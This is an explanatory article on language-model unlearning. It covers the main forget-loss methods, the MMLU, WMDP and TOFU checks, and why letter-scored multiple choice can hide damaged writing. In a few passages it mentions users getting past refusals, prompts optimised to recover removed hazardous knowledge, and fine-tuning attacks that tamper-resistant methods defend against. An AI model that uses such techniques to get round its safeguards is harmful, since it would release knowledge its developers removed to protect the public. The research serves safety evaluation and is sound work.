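# Side effects of language model unlearning that standard utility scores miss

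## How unlearning works and how its side effects are usually checked

Machine unlearning means changing a trained machine-learning model so that it no longer produces chosen knowledge. For a large language model, which writes text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) after another, this is usually done with a short extra round of training. Afterwards the model should be unable to recite a certain novel, for example, or explain how to make a virus more contagious, but should otherwise work as before. In practice, unlearning often damages other abilities too. Unlearned models can produce broken sentences, ignore instructions or fail on harmless questions that resemble the removed material, and the test scores researchers most often report can miss this damage.

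Interest in unlearning began with privacy. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation and California's Consumer Privacy Act let people demand the deletion of their data, and Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Negative Preference Optimization* that a language model may have memorised some of it. Copyright holders have made similar demands, some of them in court. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, built a benchmark for this case, using BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels as the texts to forget. A third motive is safety. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users find ways around the refusals. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue in *The WMDP Benchmark* that a model without the dangerous knowledge can't reveal it even when users get past its refusals. Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, add other uses, such as removing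 false facts or the influence of material that a company's policy no longer allows.

The obvious remedy is to delete the unwanted texts from the training data and retrain the model from scratch. For a large model this costs too much, especially when deletion requests keep arriving. European law allows thirty days for each request, as Lee and colleagues note, so a company that receives a second one a month after the first would have to retrain twice. It would also have to find the texts, and in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) doubt that anyone can locate every passage about a given target in so large a training corpus. Unlearning takes far less computation. When Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027) removed biosecurity knowledge from a model with eight billion parameters in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, each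 run took 125 training steps on batches of four texts.

### The two-part objective

Nearly all these methods minimise a sum of two terms:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\; \ell_f(\theta; D_f) + \lambda\,\ell_r(\theta; D_r)$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The forget set D_f contains the texts or questions whose content the model should lose, and the retain set D_r contains the texts used to preserve its other abilities. The forget loss ℓ_f falls as the model loses the content of D_f. The retain loss ℓ_r is low when the model still performs well on D_r, or still behaves there much as it did before unlearning. The coefficient λ ≥ 0 sets how much the retain loss counts relative to the forget loss; Fan and colleagues searched values from 1 to 5.

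For the retain loss, researchers commonly use the ordinary prediction loss on the retain texts or the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's token probabilities have moved from the original model's. Either way, the objective directly protects only what the retain set contains. Li and colleagues collected biology texts for the retain set but used Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, because their method worked better with it. Training on texts too close to the forget set tended to restore the removed knowledge. With Wikitext as the retain set, nothing in the objective separates dangerous virology from ordinary virology.

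### Three families of forget loss

Fan and colleagues sort twelve methods into three families by the forget loss they use.

**Divergence-based methods** push the model's output probabilities on the forget set away from what they were. The simplest is gradient ascent, which minimises

$$\ell_{\mathrm{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

where x is a prompt, y the text that follows it in the forget set, π_θ(y|x) the probability that the model gives to y, and 𝔼 an average over the forget set. Ordinary training raises this quantity; gradient ascent runs the same procedure backwards. The logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so the push never lets up, and the whole model can collapse.

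Negative preference optimization (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues introduced to slow that collapse, puts a floor under the loss:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

Here π_ref is the probability under the original model, and β is a positive constant. The ratio inside the brackets, r, starts at 1 and shrinks towards 0 as the model forgets. The gradient of the loss is the gradient used in gradient ascent multiplied by a weight, 2r^β/(1+r^β). This weight also falls from 1 towards 0, so answers the model has already forgotten have little further effect on training.

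How soon NPO stops depends on β. Lee and colleagues set β to 0.1, and at that value the probability of an answer must fall by a factor of ten billion before the weight drops to about 0.18. Because the probability of an answer is a product over its tokens, a fifty-token answer reaches that point when each token keeps 63% of its old probability. As β approaches 0, the weight stays at 1, and Zhang and colleagues prove that NPO then becomes gradient ascent.

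GradDiff combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. SimNPO, from *Simplicity Prevails* (2024), drops the original model from the NPO formula and divides the log-probability by the length of the answer.

**Representation-based methods** work on the model's activations, the lists of numbers that its layers pass along while it processes a text. The best known is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which comes from Li and colleagues. Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, write out both of its terms, which in the notation used here (with the forget weight set to 1) are

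$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_f}\,\lVert M_\theta(x) - c\,u\rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_r}\,\lVert M_\theta(x) - M_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\rVert^2$$

M_θ(x) is the activations of the model being trained at one intermediate layer on input x, and M_ref(x) is those of the original model. The vector u is a random direction drawn before training, and c sets its length. The first term moves the activations for every forget text towards the same random point, so that later layers receive activations unrelated to the input. The second term keeps the activations for retain texts close to their original values.

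Dang and colleagues argue that RMU's changes to a model's activations have much the same effect as raising the loss on the forget text. If small random noise with variance μ is added to the activations for that text, then by a second-order Taylor expansion the expected loss changes by about μ/2 times the trace of the loss's matrix of second derivatives. This change is positive if the loss is locally convex. The derivation assumes the noise is small and averages to zero. RMU pushes activations towards one fixed point, which may be far away, so for RMU the result is more an analogy than a proof.

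**Refusal-based methods** give the model something to say instead. The plainest version is IDK training ("I don't know"), from Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{IDK}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_f,\; y\sim D_{\mathrm{IDK}}}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

D_IDK is a list of a hundred ways to say "I do not know the answer". Training matches each forget-set question with one of these refusals and makes that refusal more likely, as in normal fine-tuning. The method needs questions, so Fan and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite their biosecurity texts as question-and-answer pairs. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same questions and refusals, but trains the model to prefer the refusal over the true answer. IDK+AP, from Yuan and colleagues, adds a term that favours normal answers over refusals on retain-set questions. *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from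 Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues, 2024) proposed ELM, which trains the model to continue a text as the original model would if the prompt described the writer as a novice. Fan and colleagues group ELM with these methods, although its stated aim is to produce fluent, uninformed text rather than refusals.

Yuan and colleagues distinguish unlearning methods that specify what the model should answer on the forget set (IDK training and DPO) from those that specify only what must disappear (gradient ascent, NPO and RMU). The second group leaves open what the model will write instead, which matters for side effects.

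### The usual checks

Most researchers use MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, to check whether unlearning has damaged a model's other abilities. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the exam, which is assembled from practice questions for students and professionals. It covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law, and its test set has 14,079 questions with four options each. Each prompt ends with the word "Answer:". The software then compares the probabilities the model gives to the tokens A, B, C and D, counts the most probable one as the model's answer, and reports the share of correct answers. Guessing gives 25%. The model never has to write a sentence, so its score can stay about the same even if its writing gets much worse.

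WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, uses the same format to measure forgetting. Its questions cover knowledge in biology, computer security and chemistry that could help an attacker, so the goal is a score near 25%. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) reports that the biology test has 1,273 questions, and it ran WMDP and part of MMLU through the same public evaluation software. This convenience partly explains why the pair became standard. Gandikota and colleagues reported a typical result, which was close to a complete success on these two measures. When they applied RMU to Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, accuracy on WMDP's biology questions fell from 64.4% to 30.5%, while accuracy on MMLU fell only from 58.5% to 57.5%.

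For privacy research the usual benchmark is TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, which *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls the "de facto testbed" of the field. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 authors, with twenty question-and-answer pairs about each. They fine-tuned models on all 4,000 pairs and then tried to make them forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. What they call "model utility" combines three measures:

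- the probability of the correct answer, adjusted for its length or, on some questions, taken as a share among the given options;
- ROUGE-L recall, the share of the correct answer's words that turn up in the same order in the model's reply;
- the truth ratio, which divides the average probability of several false answers by that of a reworded true one, rescaled so that higher is better.

Model utility combines three metrics, each computed on questions about the remaining fictitious authors, about real authors and about general facts. It is the harmonic mean of the nine resulting scores, which range from 0 to 1. A single low score lowers a harmonic mean much more than an ordinary average. With eight scores of 0.9 and one of 0.05, the harmonic mean is 0.31 and the ordinary average is 0.81.

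A damaged model is less likely to score well on this average than on MMLU, and part of the average depends on text that the model writes. But recall measures only how much of the right answer appears, regardless of what else the model writes. Every item is also a short factual question, and none requires the model to keep to a format, reason in steps or work from a passage. The meaning of "model utility" also varies between papers. Yuan and colleagues use the name for a different harmonic mean, with three additional measures and only the retain set. Fan and colleagues raise the more basic objection that fine-tuning a model on TOFU makes it noticeably worse at following instructions, so the model is already damaged before unlearning starts.

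The last common check is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a text of T tokens:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t})\right)$$

Here p is the probability that the model gives to token y_t, given the tokens before it. A perplexity of 6 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among six equally likely tokens. Researchers can compute the unlearned model's perplexity on ordinary human text to check whether it still predicts language well. They can also have the unlearned model generate text and compute the perplexity of that text with a second, unmodified model. Gandikota and colleagues call this second use reverse perplexity and apply it to prompts from the forget set.

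In the Zephyr experiment with the one-point loss on MMLU, reverse perplexity rose from 6.0 to 24.8, a sign that the text was very hard for a normal model to predict. But a low reverse perplexity doesn't prove that the writing is good. On Llama-3-8B, RMU did far more harm by other tests, with MMLU falling from 62.1% to 40.1%, yet reverse perplexity improved from 9.1 to 4.1, probably in part because repetitive text is easy to predict.

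### What counts as a side effect

All of these checks need a baseline, which is usually the original model's accuracy. This works for abilities far from the forget set. It does not work on the forget set itself, because the original model still has the knowledge that unlearning is meant to remove. Close to the forget set, it is hard to tell which losses are intended and which are damage.

The theory of unlearning offers a better yardstick, the retrained reference: a model trained from the start without the forget set. In the strict version, which *Continual Learning and Private Unlearning* (2022) calls exact unlearning, an adversary could not tell the unlearned model from a retrained one. Lee and colleagues put the ideal in terms of behaviour. For any measure m and any set of prompts D, the two models should score about the same:

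$$m(f_{\mathrm{unlearned}}, D) \approx m(f_{\mathrm{retrained}}, D)$$

A side effect is any difference between the two sides except leftover knowledge of the forget set, which means that the forgetting is incomplete.

A reference model retrained without the forget set would lack the facts that only that set contained. It would still write fluent sentences and follow instructions, because it would have learned to do so from the rest of its training data. If a user pasted in a passage about the missing facts, it would answer from the passage, as any model can with a news story that appeared after its training ended.

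A model that answers a forget-set question with gibberish passes a test of forgetting, but a model retrained without the forget set would not answer that way. TOFU makes this possible to check because its invented authors enter the model only through fine-tuning, which anyone can repeat without the forget set. Yuan and colleagues examined such a retrained model and found that it made things up. When asked about the parents of one invented author, it said the father was a makeup artist and the mother a research scientist; in the dataset he is a civil engineer and she is unemployed. GPT-4o, acting as judge, classed the answers to 74% of the forget-set questions as hallucinations, meaning plausible but false. Their average ROUGE score was still 0.41, since a wrong answer in the right form shares many words with the right one. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports that several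 unlearning methods score far below the retrained model on this measure because their replies are mostly nonsense. Compared with the retrained model, those low scores are a sign of damage, though a test that rewards the lowest possible score would count them as better forgetting.

Yao and colleagues say that matching a retrained model is not their goal, and they accept unreadable strings as replies to harmful prompts. They argue that a developer with a small budget and only examples of bad answers to train on should stop the bad answers first. This is reasonable for prompts that no honest user would type, but much less convincing when the forget set consists of biology papers, since students ask about biology too.

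A side effect is not always harmful. A model that answers "I don't know" to a forget-set question differs from a reference model that would have guessed, but most users would prefer the admission. Yuan and colleagues recommend against imitating the guesses because people may believe them and pass them on.

Over-forgetting is the loss of knowledge or ability outside the forget set, such as knowledge of a closely related fact. Yuan and colleagues used NPO, together with ordinary training on the retain set, to remove 5% of TOFU's authors. They then asked how many novels Yevgeny Grimkov, who was not one of those authors, had published. The model's answer was five, but the correct answer is nine. The error counts as a side effect because a reference model would have trained on that question, and fine-tuned models of this kind reproduce their training answers almost word for word.

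Whether losing a fact counts as over-forgetting depends on where else the fact appears. In MUSE, the forget set is the Harry Potter novels and the retain set is a fan encyclopedia about them. A model retrained without the novels would still learn the spells listed in the encyclopedia, so an unlearned model that has lost them has over-forgotten. Losing a line of dialogue found only in the novels is not over-forgetting, because the retrained model would not have learned it either.

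Outside benchmarks like these, researchers don't have the reference model, and Yuan and colleagues add that nobody can predict how it would behave on the forget set. In practice, researchers reason about what it would do, or use the original model in its place on tasks far from the forget set, where leaving out a few texts should change very little. In *Generative Model Unlearning*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reject retraining as the standard for models that generate text. Besides the cost, they object that models with similar weights may still write different things, and that information can survive in paraphrases and associations after the exact wording is gone. The objection about weights does not apply to comparisons of behaviour, but the one about paraphrases does, because a model retrained without a given list of texts could still learn their content from the rest of its data.

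### When developers want to lose more

Some developers who unlearn hazardous knowledge deliberately try to remove more than retraining without the forget set would. Li and colleagues sort knowledge into three layers by hazard: basic biology, which should stay; expert material, such as methods for reconstructing viruses, that leads towards instructions for a weapon; and the instructions themselves, which must not be available. WMDP tests the middle layer, and the plan is to remove it so that the instructions go too. The forget set is only a sample of biology papers that represents a whole field. A model retrained without those papers would probably still learn much of the field from other sources, so retraining would not remove enough for this purpose.

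When the goal is privacy, overshooting is itself a failure. Lee and colleagues test whether an outsider can tell that a text was once in the training data. If the model assigns a much lower probability to a person's record than to comparable records it has never seen, the gap reveals that the model was trained on that record. Unlearning private data should therefore match the reference, whereas for weapons knowledge the reference is closer to a minimum.

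A developer who wants to remove more knowledge still has to say how much more. The result should be compared with a model trained without the whole middle layer of knowledge, which would still write fluently and know introductory biology. Li and colleagues judged their own results by this standard. An early version of their method, called CUT, kept MMLU scores for college biology and college computer science largely intact but sharply lowered those for virology and computer security. They concluded that it had unlearned too much, because it had removed introductory knowledge of both subjects. They left chemistry out of the unlearning experiments because they were unsure that the gain in safety would be worth the loss of general ability. They suggested that companies give virologists and others with a legitimate need controlled access to the original model.

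## Why multiple-choice accuracy can survive when writing ability does not

MMLU scoring checks only which of four letters a model ranks highest, whereas writing an answer requires the model to choose each token from its whole vocabulary. Unlearning can therefore ruin a model's writing without changing its MMLU score, as long as the top-ranked letter for each question stays the same.

### Ranking four letters and writing a sentence

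At every step a language model computes a number, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j\in V} e^{z_j}}$$

Here z_i is the logit of token i and V is the vocabulary, which for Zephyr-7B has about 32,000 tokens. The denominator is the same for every token, so it drops out of the ratio between any two of them:

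$$\frac{p_A}{p_B} = e^{\,z_A - z_B}$$

If a meaningless token rises from almost zero to 99% of the probability, the probabilities of A, B, C and D all shrink by the same factor, so the most likely of the four letters stays the same. The original MMLU scoring method uses only that letter, so accuracy doesn't change.

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, give a name to the quantity that this method ignores. For a prompt x and a set of options L, the probability mass on answer choices is

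$$\mathrm{PMA}(L,x) = \sum_{\ell\in L} P(\ell\mid x)$$

The experiment measured the total probability that six ordinary language models put on the answer options in MMLU and two other tests, using different prompt formats. In one GPT-3 model, davinci, this total rose substantially from one format to the next while accuracy stayed about the same. OPT-30B was most accurate with the format that put the least probability on the options. In two models with more instruction training, FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003, total probability and accuracy rose together. None of these models had undergone unlearning, so the experiment supports only the premise that a model's ranking of the options and their total probability can vary separately.

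Free writing also depends on the answer options' total probability. At each step, software picks a token from the whole vocabulary, either the most probable one or one drawn at random in proportion to the probabilities. It adds that token to the prompt and runs the model again. If the options' combined probability is one in a hundred thousand, the model will almost never write any of them.

We might expect this from divergence-based methods in particular, because probabilities must add up to one. When training lowers the probability of the forget-set text, other tokens must become more likely, and the forget loss doesn't determine which. Those tokens may be useless ones, and if the change spreads to ordinary prompts, they may become more likely there too. A retain set of Wikipedia articles gives little direct protection, because the articles are not much like chats or exam questions.

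### An example with invented numbers

The logits in this table are invented. The vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, the correct answer is B, and "junk" stands for a single meaningless word fragment.

| Token | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 11.2% | 7 | 0.0002% |
| B (correct) | 18 | 83.1% | 8 | 0.0006% |
| C | 15 | 4.1% | 6 | 0.00008% |
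| D | 14 | 1.5% | 5 | 0.00003% |
| Junk | 2 | 0.00001% | 20 | 99.992% |
| The other 31,995 tokens together | 0 each | 0.04% | 0 each | 0.007% |

The four letters rank B, A, C, D by probability both before and after unlearning, so the software marks the question correct both times. If this happens on every question, accuracy doesn't change. But the total probability of the four letters has dropped from 99.96% to about 0.001%. A model that always writes its most probable token now writes the junk fragment, and one that samples at random writes B about once in 163,000 attempts. Once written, the fragment becomes part of the prompt for the next token, and if the model responds in the same way, it writes the fragment again.

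Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* gives an example of an ordinary model whose most probable next token is "Zygote". Its answer is still marked correct because the right letter is more probable than the other three. Fan and colleagues measured logits after NPO and found that malformed tokens scored far higher than the answer letters. However, they tested questions on the forget topic, where the ranking of the letters also changed.

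A healthy chat model may rank another token above the answer letters and still be right, for example by opening its reply with "The" and giving the correct answer six words later. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that the first-token probabilities of instruction-tuned models are a very poor guide to what the models go on to write. In *Look at the Text* (2024), written answers generally scored better on MMLU than first-token choices did. Letter scoring therefore tends to understate a healthy chat model's ability, but it can overstate ability after unlearning.

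### How small errors add up over a long answer

The table shows an extreme case, in which the very first token is wrong. Milder damage can leave the letters on top after "Answer:" and still spoil longer text. Suppose each token has a small probability ε of being one that doesn't belong, and suppose these errors are independent. The chance that an answer of n tokens contains none is

$$P(\text{no error}) = (1-\varepsilon)^n$$

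| Error rate per token | One-token answer without error | 200-token answer without error | Average errors in 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 81.9% | 0.2 |
| 0.5% | 99.5% | 36.7% | 1 |
| 1% | 99% | 13.4% | 2 |
| 2% | 98% | 1.8% | 4 |

If unlearning caused a model to get 1% of tokens wrong, a model that previously answered 60% of MMLU questions correctly would lose about 0.6 points, even if it had to write out the letter of each answer. Most researchers would attribute such a small drop to noise. But only about one in seven of the model's 200-token answers would be free of errors.

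*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to find the length at which a model's success rate falls to a chosen level s, which is ln(s)/ln(1−ε). With ε at 1%, half of all answers contain an error by 69 tokens, or roughly two or three sentences. To keep a 50% success rate at 200 tokens, the model would need an error rate below 0.35%.

These figures assume that errors are independent, which Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) reject in *Beyond Exponential Decay*. They draw on research in which only about 9% of the tokens in natural text depended much on distant context. They expect errors on the rest to become very rare as the text builds up, and they point out that models often correct themselves midway. They propose separate error rates for the two groups. Under that model, with a 1% error rate on 18 decisive tokens out of 200 and none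 elsewhere, 83% of answers are free of errors, compared with 13% when the 1% rate applies to all 200 tokens. Their paper synthesizes other people's results, and nobody has yet measured all its quantities on one benchmark. It also describes undamaged models, whereas unlearning might well cause errors on the easy tokens too, such as the second half of a common word.

Errors may also make further errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that matched words to numbers and asked them to keep a running total as words came up. They then edited the conversation to make a chosen share of the model's earlier totals wrong. Models were less accurate at turn 100 when more of the earlier totals were wrong, and larger models did not resist this better. Models trained to reason at length before answering were largely unaffected, but Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B, which many unlearning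 experiments use, lack this training. Each step in the experiment was an addition rather than a token, so the result only suggests how a stray token affects the rest of a sentence.

How far an error spreads probably depends on the kind of text. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) derives an upper limit on the accumulated error when each token depends mainly on its near neighbours, as in code, and a lower limit for text with long-range dependence, such as creative writing. The 200-token column is therefore a rough guide to why testing the same model on one token and on a long answer can give such different results.

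### Scoring by letter and scoring by text

Multiple-choice questions don't have to be scored by letter. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, compare two common rules. Let M be the model, q the question, a₁ to a₄ the texts of the four answers, and p the full prompt, with the question, the lettered options and the word "Answer:". The first rule takes the most probable letter:

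$$\hat{\ell} = \arg\max_{\ell\in\{A,B,C,D\}} \Pr(\ell\mid p;\,M)$$

The other takes the most probable answer text:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a\in\{a_1,a_2,a_3,a_4\}} \frac{1}{|a|}\,\log \Pr(a\mid q;\,M)$$

Here |a| is the length of the answer in tokens. Without the division by length, short answers would have an advantage, because every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one. For example, a three-token answer with a probability of 0.3 per token has a total probability of 0.027, while a six-token answer at 0.5 per token has only 0.016, even though each of its tokens is more probable. Dividing by length ranks the longer answer first.

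Text scoring covers more of the model's behaviour, since every token of the answer counts and the model isn't shown a list of options. But it still only ranks four candidates. The model could give a junk token 99% of the probability at every position and still be scored correct, as long as the right answer's tokens were slightly more probable than those of the wrong answers. The software also supplies the earlier words of each answer when scoring the later ones, so the model never has to continue from its own mistakes.

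Evaluators can also have the model write its answer letter and grade that output. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) uses this method, partly because many companies don't give outsiders access to token probabilities. It would catch the damage in the invented example because accuracy would fall to about zero, far below the 25% expected from guessing. It would still miss damage that begins after the first token.

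For ordinary models, it hardly matters whether the software ranks the answer letters by probability or reads the letter the model writes. Hugging Face scored LLaMA-65B at 63.6% by the first method and 63.7% by the second. The standard MMLU prompt includes five worked examples, and Wiegreffe and colleagues found that even one example with lettered options brings the total probability on those options close to 100%. Scoring by the full text of the answers, with the letter in front, gave LLaMA-65B only 48.8%, but it raised the score of a smaller model, Falcon-7B, from 25.4% to 35.0%. Two papers that report "MMLU" may therefore have measured different things.

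Feng and colleagues show how much the choice of scoring rule can matter after unlearning. To test whether the removed knowledge was really gone, they used prompts optimised to bring it back. With such a prompt, accuracy on WMDP's biology questions was 53.9% when scored by the most probable letter, but 26.3% when scored by the answers the model wrote. The first score suggests that unlearning had merely hidden much of the knowledge, while the second gives little sign of it. When they trained unlearned models further, letter scores tended to return to the original model's level, but text scores did not, especially after NPO.

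Another of their experiments comes closer to the argument about junk tokens. They took Zephyr-7B and versions of it unlearned with RMU and NPO, and used the first 100 questions from each part of WMDP. For each question they searched for a short string of tokens that would make the model succeed, under three definitions of success:

- CHOOSE: the correct letter is more probable than the other three letters.
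- OPTION: the correct letter is more probable than every other token in the vocabulary.
- GENERATE: the model writes out the text of the correct answer.

The unlearned models did only slightly worse than the original on CHOOSE but much worse on OPTION. The two formats differ only in which tokens the correct letter is compared with, so the extra loss on OPTION must come from tokens other than A to D scoring higher than the correct letter, as the argument predicts. On GENERATE, the RMU model did worse than the original and the NPO model did better, so even the comparison between the two methods depends on the format.

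Most of these questions are about the forgotten subjects, where a lower score is the goal, so the experiment can't show how much useful ability the models lost. The chemistry questions are a partial exception because none of the models had unlearned chemistry. On these, the RMU model stayed close to the original on both CHOOSE and OPTION, and the NPO models did worse on both. Ranking four letters was enough to reveal some of NPO's damage in this case, so letter scoring doesn't always miss it. Feng and colleagues tested few methods and only academic datasets. They present their results as proof that the problem exists and don't estimate how common it is. They recommend testing models in the formats people will use and reporting the results for each.

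### Objections

Badly damaged models usually do lose points on MMLU. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3-8B scored 46% after NPO and 60% after RMU, so MMLU alone was enough to show that the two were not equally harmless. Real unlearning need not move the logits of all four letters by similar amounts, as the invented example does. In that example, B starts 2 logits ahead of A, and any change that raises A by more than 2 relative to B makes the model answer incorrectly. The first answers to change are those on which the model was nearly undecided. A drop in MMLU is therefore good evidence of damage, but a steady score is much weaker evidence that there is none.

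Some of the score may not depend on understanding the questions. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to pick MMLU answers from the options alone, without seeing the question. It got 39% right. They add that a model that sees the question won't necessarily use cues in the options, so a damaged model could score below 39%.

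Multiple-choice tests are also practical because they are fast, objective and easy to repeat. Two laboratories that run the same software on the same model should get nearly the same score, which helps when a researcher has to compare dozens of training settings. Chandak and colleagues found that scoring written answers against a reference cost no more in practice than a multiple-choice test. But multiple choice is probably still the cheapest check during training when it is scored from the probabilities of the four answer letters, because the model doesn't have to write anything.

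Written answers also need a judge, usually another language model, and judges make far fewer mistakes when they can compare an answer with the correct one. Chandak and colleagues had a model answer hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can verify. They then measured how well other grading methods agreed with the program, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. DeepSeek-V3, a large model, scored 0.72 when it judged the answers unaided and 0.98 when it was given the correct answer. A model with only 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 when given the correct answer. The multiple-choice version of the same problems scored 0.26, mostly because it gave credit for problems that the model could not solve without the options. Judges' mistakes are therefore a poor reason to prefer multiple choice for questions with a known answer.

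A judge's scores for fluency or helpfulness call for more caution than its scores for correctness, because there is no reference answer to compare with. A judge that checks only for the right answer will mark a coherent wrong answer and gibberish as equally wrong, so researchers still have to read some of the text or score its quality separately.

### When the argument holds

Multiple-choice accuracy can survive the loss of writing ability when the score is computed only from the probabilities of the answer options. The damage must either make other tokens more probable than the options without changing the options' order, or appear only after the first token. If unlearning has scrambled that order, accuracy falls towards 25%, or towards whatever score the model would get from a leftover preference for one position in the list. This explanation can't establish that a particular model is damaged,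 because a healthy model also keeps its MMLU score.

One check is to report the total probability on the answer options alongside accuracy. This takes no extra run of the model because the software has already computed the logits. If the total on the four letters falls from 99% in the original model to 1% in the unlearned model, something has changed that accuracy doesn't reflect. Looking at the tokens that gained probability will show whether they are junk or the start of an ordinary sentence. The check covers only the first token, so finding damage that appears later in an answer requires having the model write one.

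## Twelve methods scored by multiple choice and by open answers

Fan and colleagues applied twelve unlearning methods to the same model and scored each resulting model twice, once by the multiple-choice option it ranked highest and once by the answer it wrote. They surveyed earlier tests of these methods and found none that used written answers to judge forgetting on WMDP. They first posted the study in October 2025, and a revised version is due at WSDM 2027, a conference on web search and data mining.

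### How the study worked

The starting model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, and the forget set came from WMDP's biology texts. The researchers searched over λ, learning rates from 1 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵, and, for NPO, SimNPO, DPO and IDK+AP, values of β from 0.01 to 0.1. The choice of β makes a large difference to NPO. At 0.1, its push weakens when the probability has dropped by a factor of 10¹⁰, but at 0.01 the same weakening requires a drop by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰.

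Seven of the methods were GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO, RMU, ELM, DPO and IDK+AP. The other five build on NPO or RMU:

- NPO+SAM looks for weights at which small later changes won't undo the forgetting.
- NPO+IRM tries to make the forgetting survive later training on unrelated tasks.
- Representation rerouting (RR) turns the activations for forget texts away from their original direction, where RMU pulls them towards a random point.
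- RMU+LAT disturbs the model's activations during training, so that it learns to withstand attempts to bring the knowledge back.
- TAR, short for tampering attack resistance, rehearses an attacker's fine-tuning while it unlearns.

Three multiple-choice tests measured utility: MMLU, MathQA (mathematical word problems) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). Two more tests required written answers. IFEval checks whether replies obey instructions such as a word limit, and GSM8K consists of school arithmetic problems that the model solves in text. NPO+IRM, one of the twelve methods, uses 48 GSM8K problems at every unlearning step, which gives it an advantage on that test and makes its score there a poor guide to how much reasoning it preserved.

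### The entailment score

Fan and colleagues judged written answers about the forgotten topic with a natural language inference model, which predicts whether one text implies another. The tested model's reply is the premise and the reference answer is the hypothesis. For example, a reply that someone could rebuild a deadly virus implies the reference answer "Re-creating dangerous pathogens". The entailment score is the share of replies that imply the reference answer, so a low score on the forget set means the replies contain little of the forgotten knowledge. Two worked examples precede each question so that the tested model doesn't lose points for answering in the wrong format.

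They computed the score with a small inference model, a larger one and GPT-4o-mini:

| Method | Small inference model | Larger inference model | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| GradDiff | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| NPO | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| SimNPO | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| NPO+SAM | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| NPO+IRM | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| RMU | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
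| RR | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| RMU+LAT | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| TAR | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ELM | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| DPO | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| IDK+AP | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

GPT-4o-mini scores the original model lower than the other two judges do, but all three rank the methods in nearly the same order. For the two inference models, the 95% confidence intervals extend at most three points above or below the score, so chance doesn't explain a gap like the one between NPO and RMU.

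Even with this agreement, it is unclear what a score of zero means, because a polite refusal, a fluent wrong answer and a string of junk all get the same score. In the one example that Fan and colleagues print, the question also lists the four options, and the original model copies the right one, including its letter. If all the prompts look like this, a model that knew nothing and copied an option at random would score about 0.25. A score of 0.02 would then show that the model is no longer giving even uninformed answers. That could be a success for a method that trains refusals, but it is a warning for NPO, which doesn't.

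### The same wrong letter from two models

The printed example is a question about the risk that comes with obtaining virions (complete virus particles) when synthesising the genome of an RNA virus. The correct option is B, but the models unlearned with NPO and RMU both choose D. By WMDP's usual scoring, they have forgotten equally well. When asked to write an answer, the NPO model repeats the fragment "@nate" and the RMU model writes "it is not the way it is added by someone". Neither reply is useful, although RMU's consists of English words in a plausible order.

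Both models give D the highest logit of the four answer letters, but their logits otherwise differ. After NPO, all four letters have similarly low logits, far below those of malformed tokens, and D leads by only a small margin. After RMU, the logits look much more like the original model's, but the order of the letters has changed. Over many questions, both patterns would produce a WMDP score near 25%, so the score can't be used to distinguish them.

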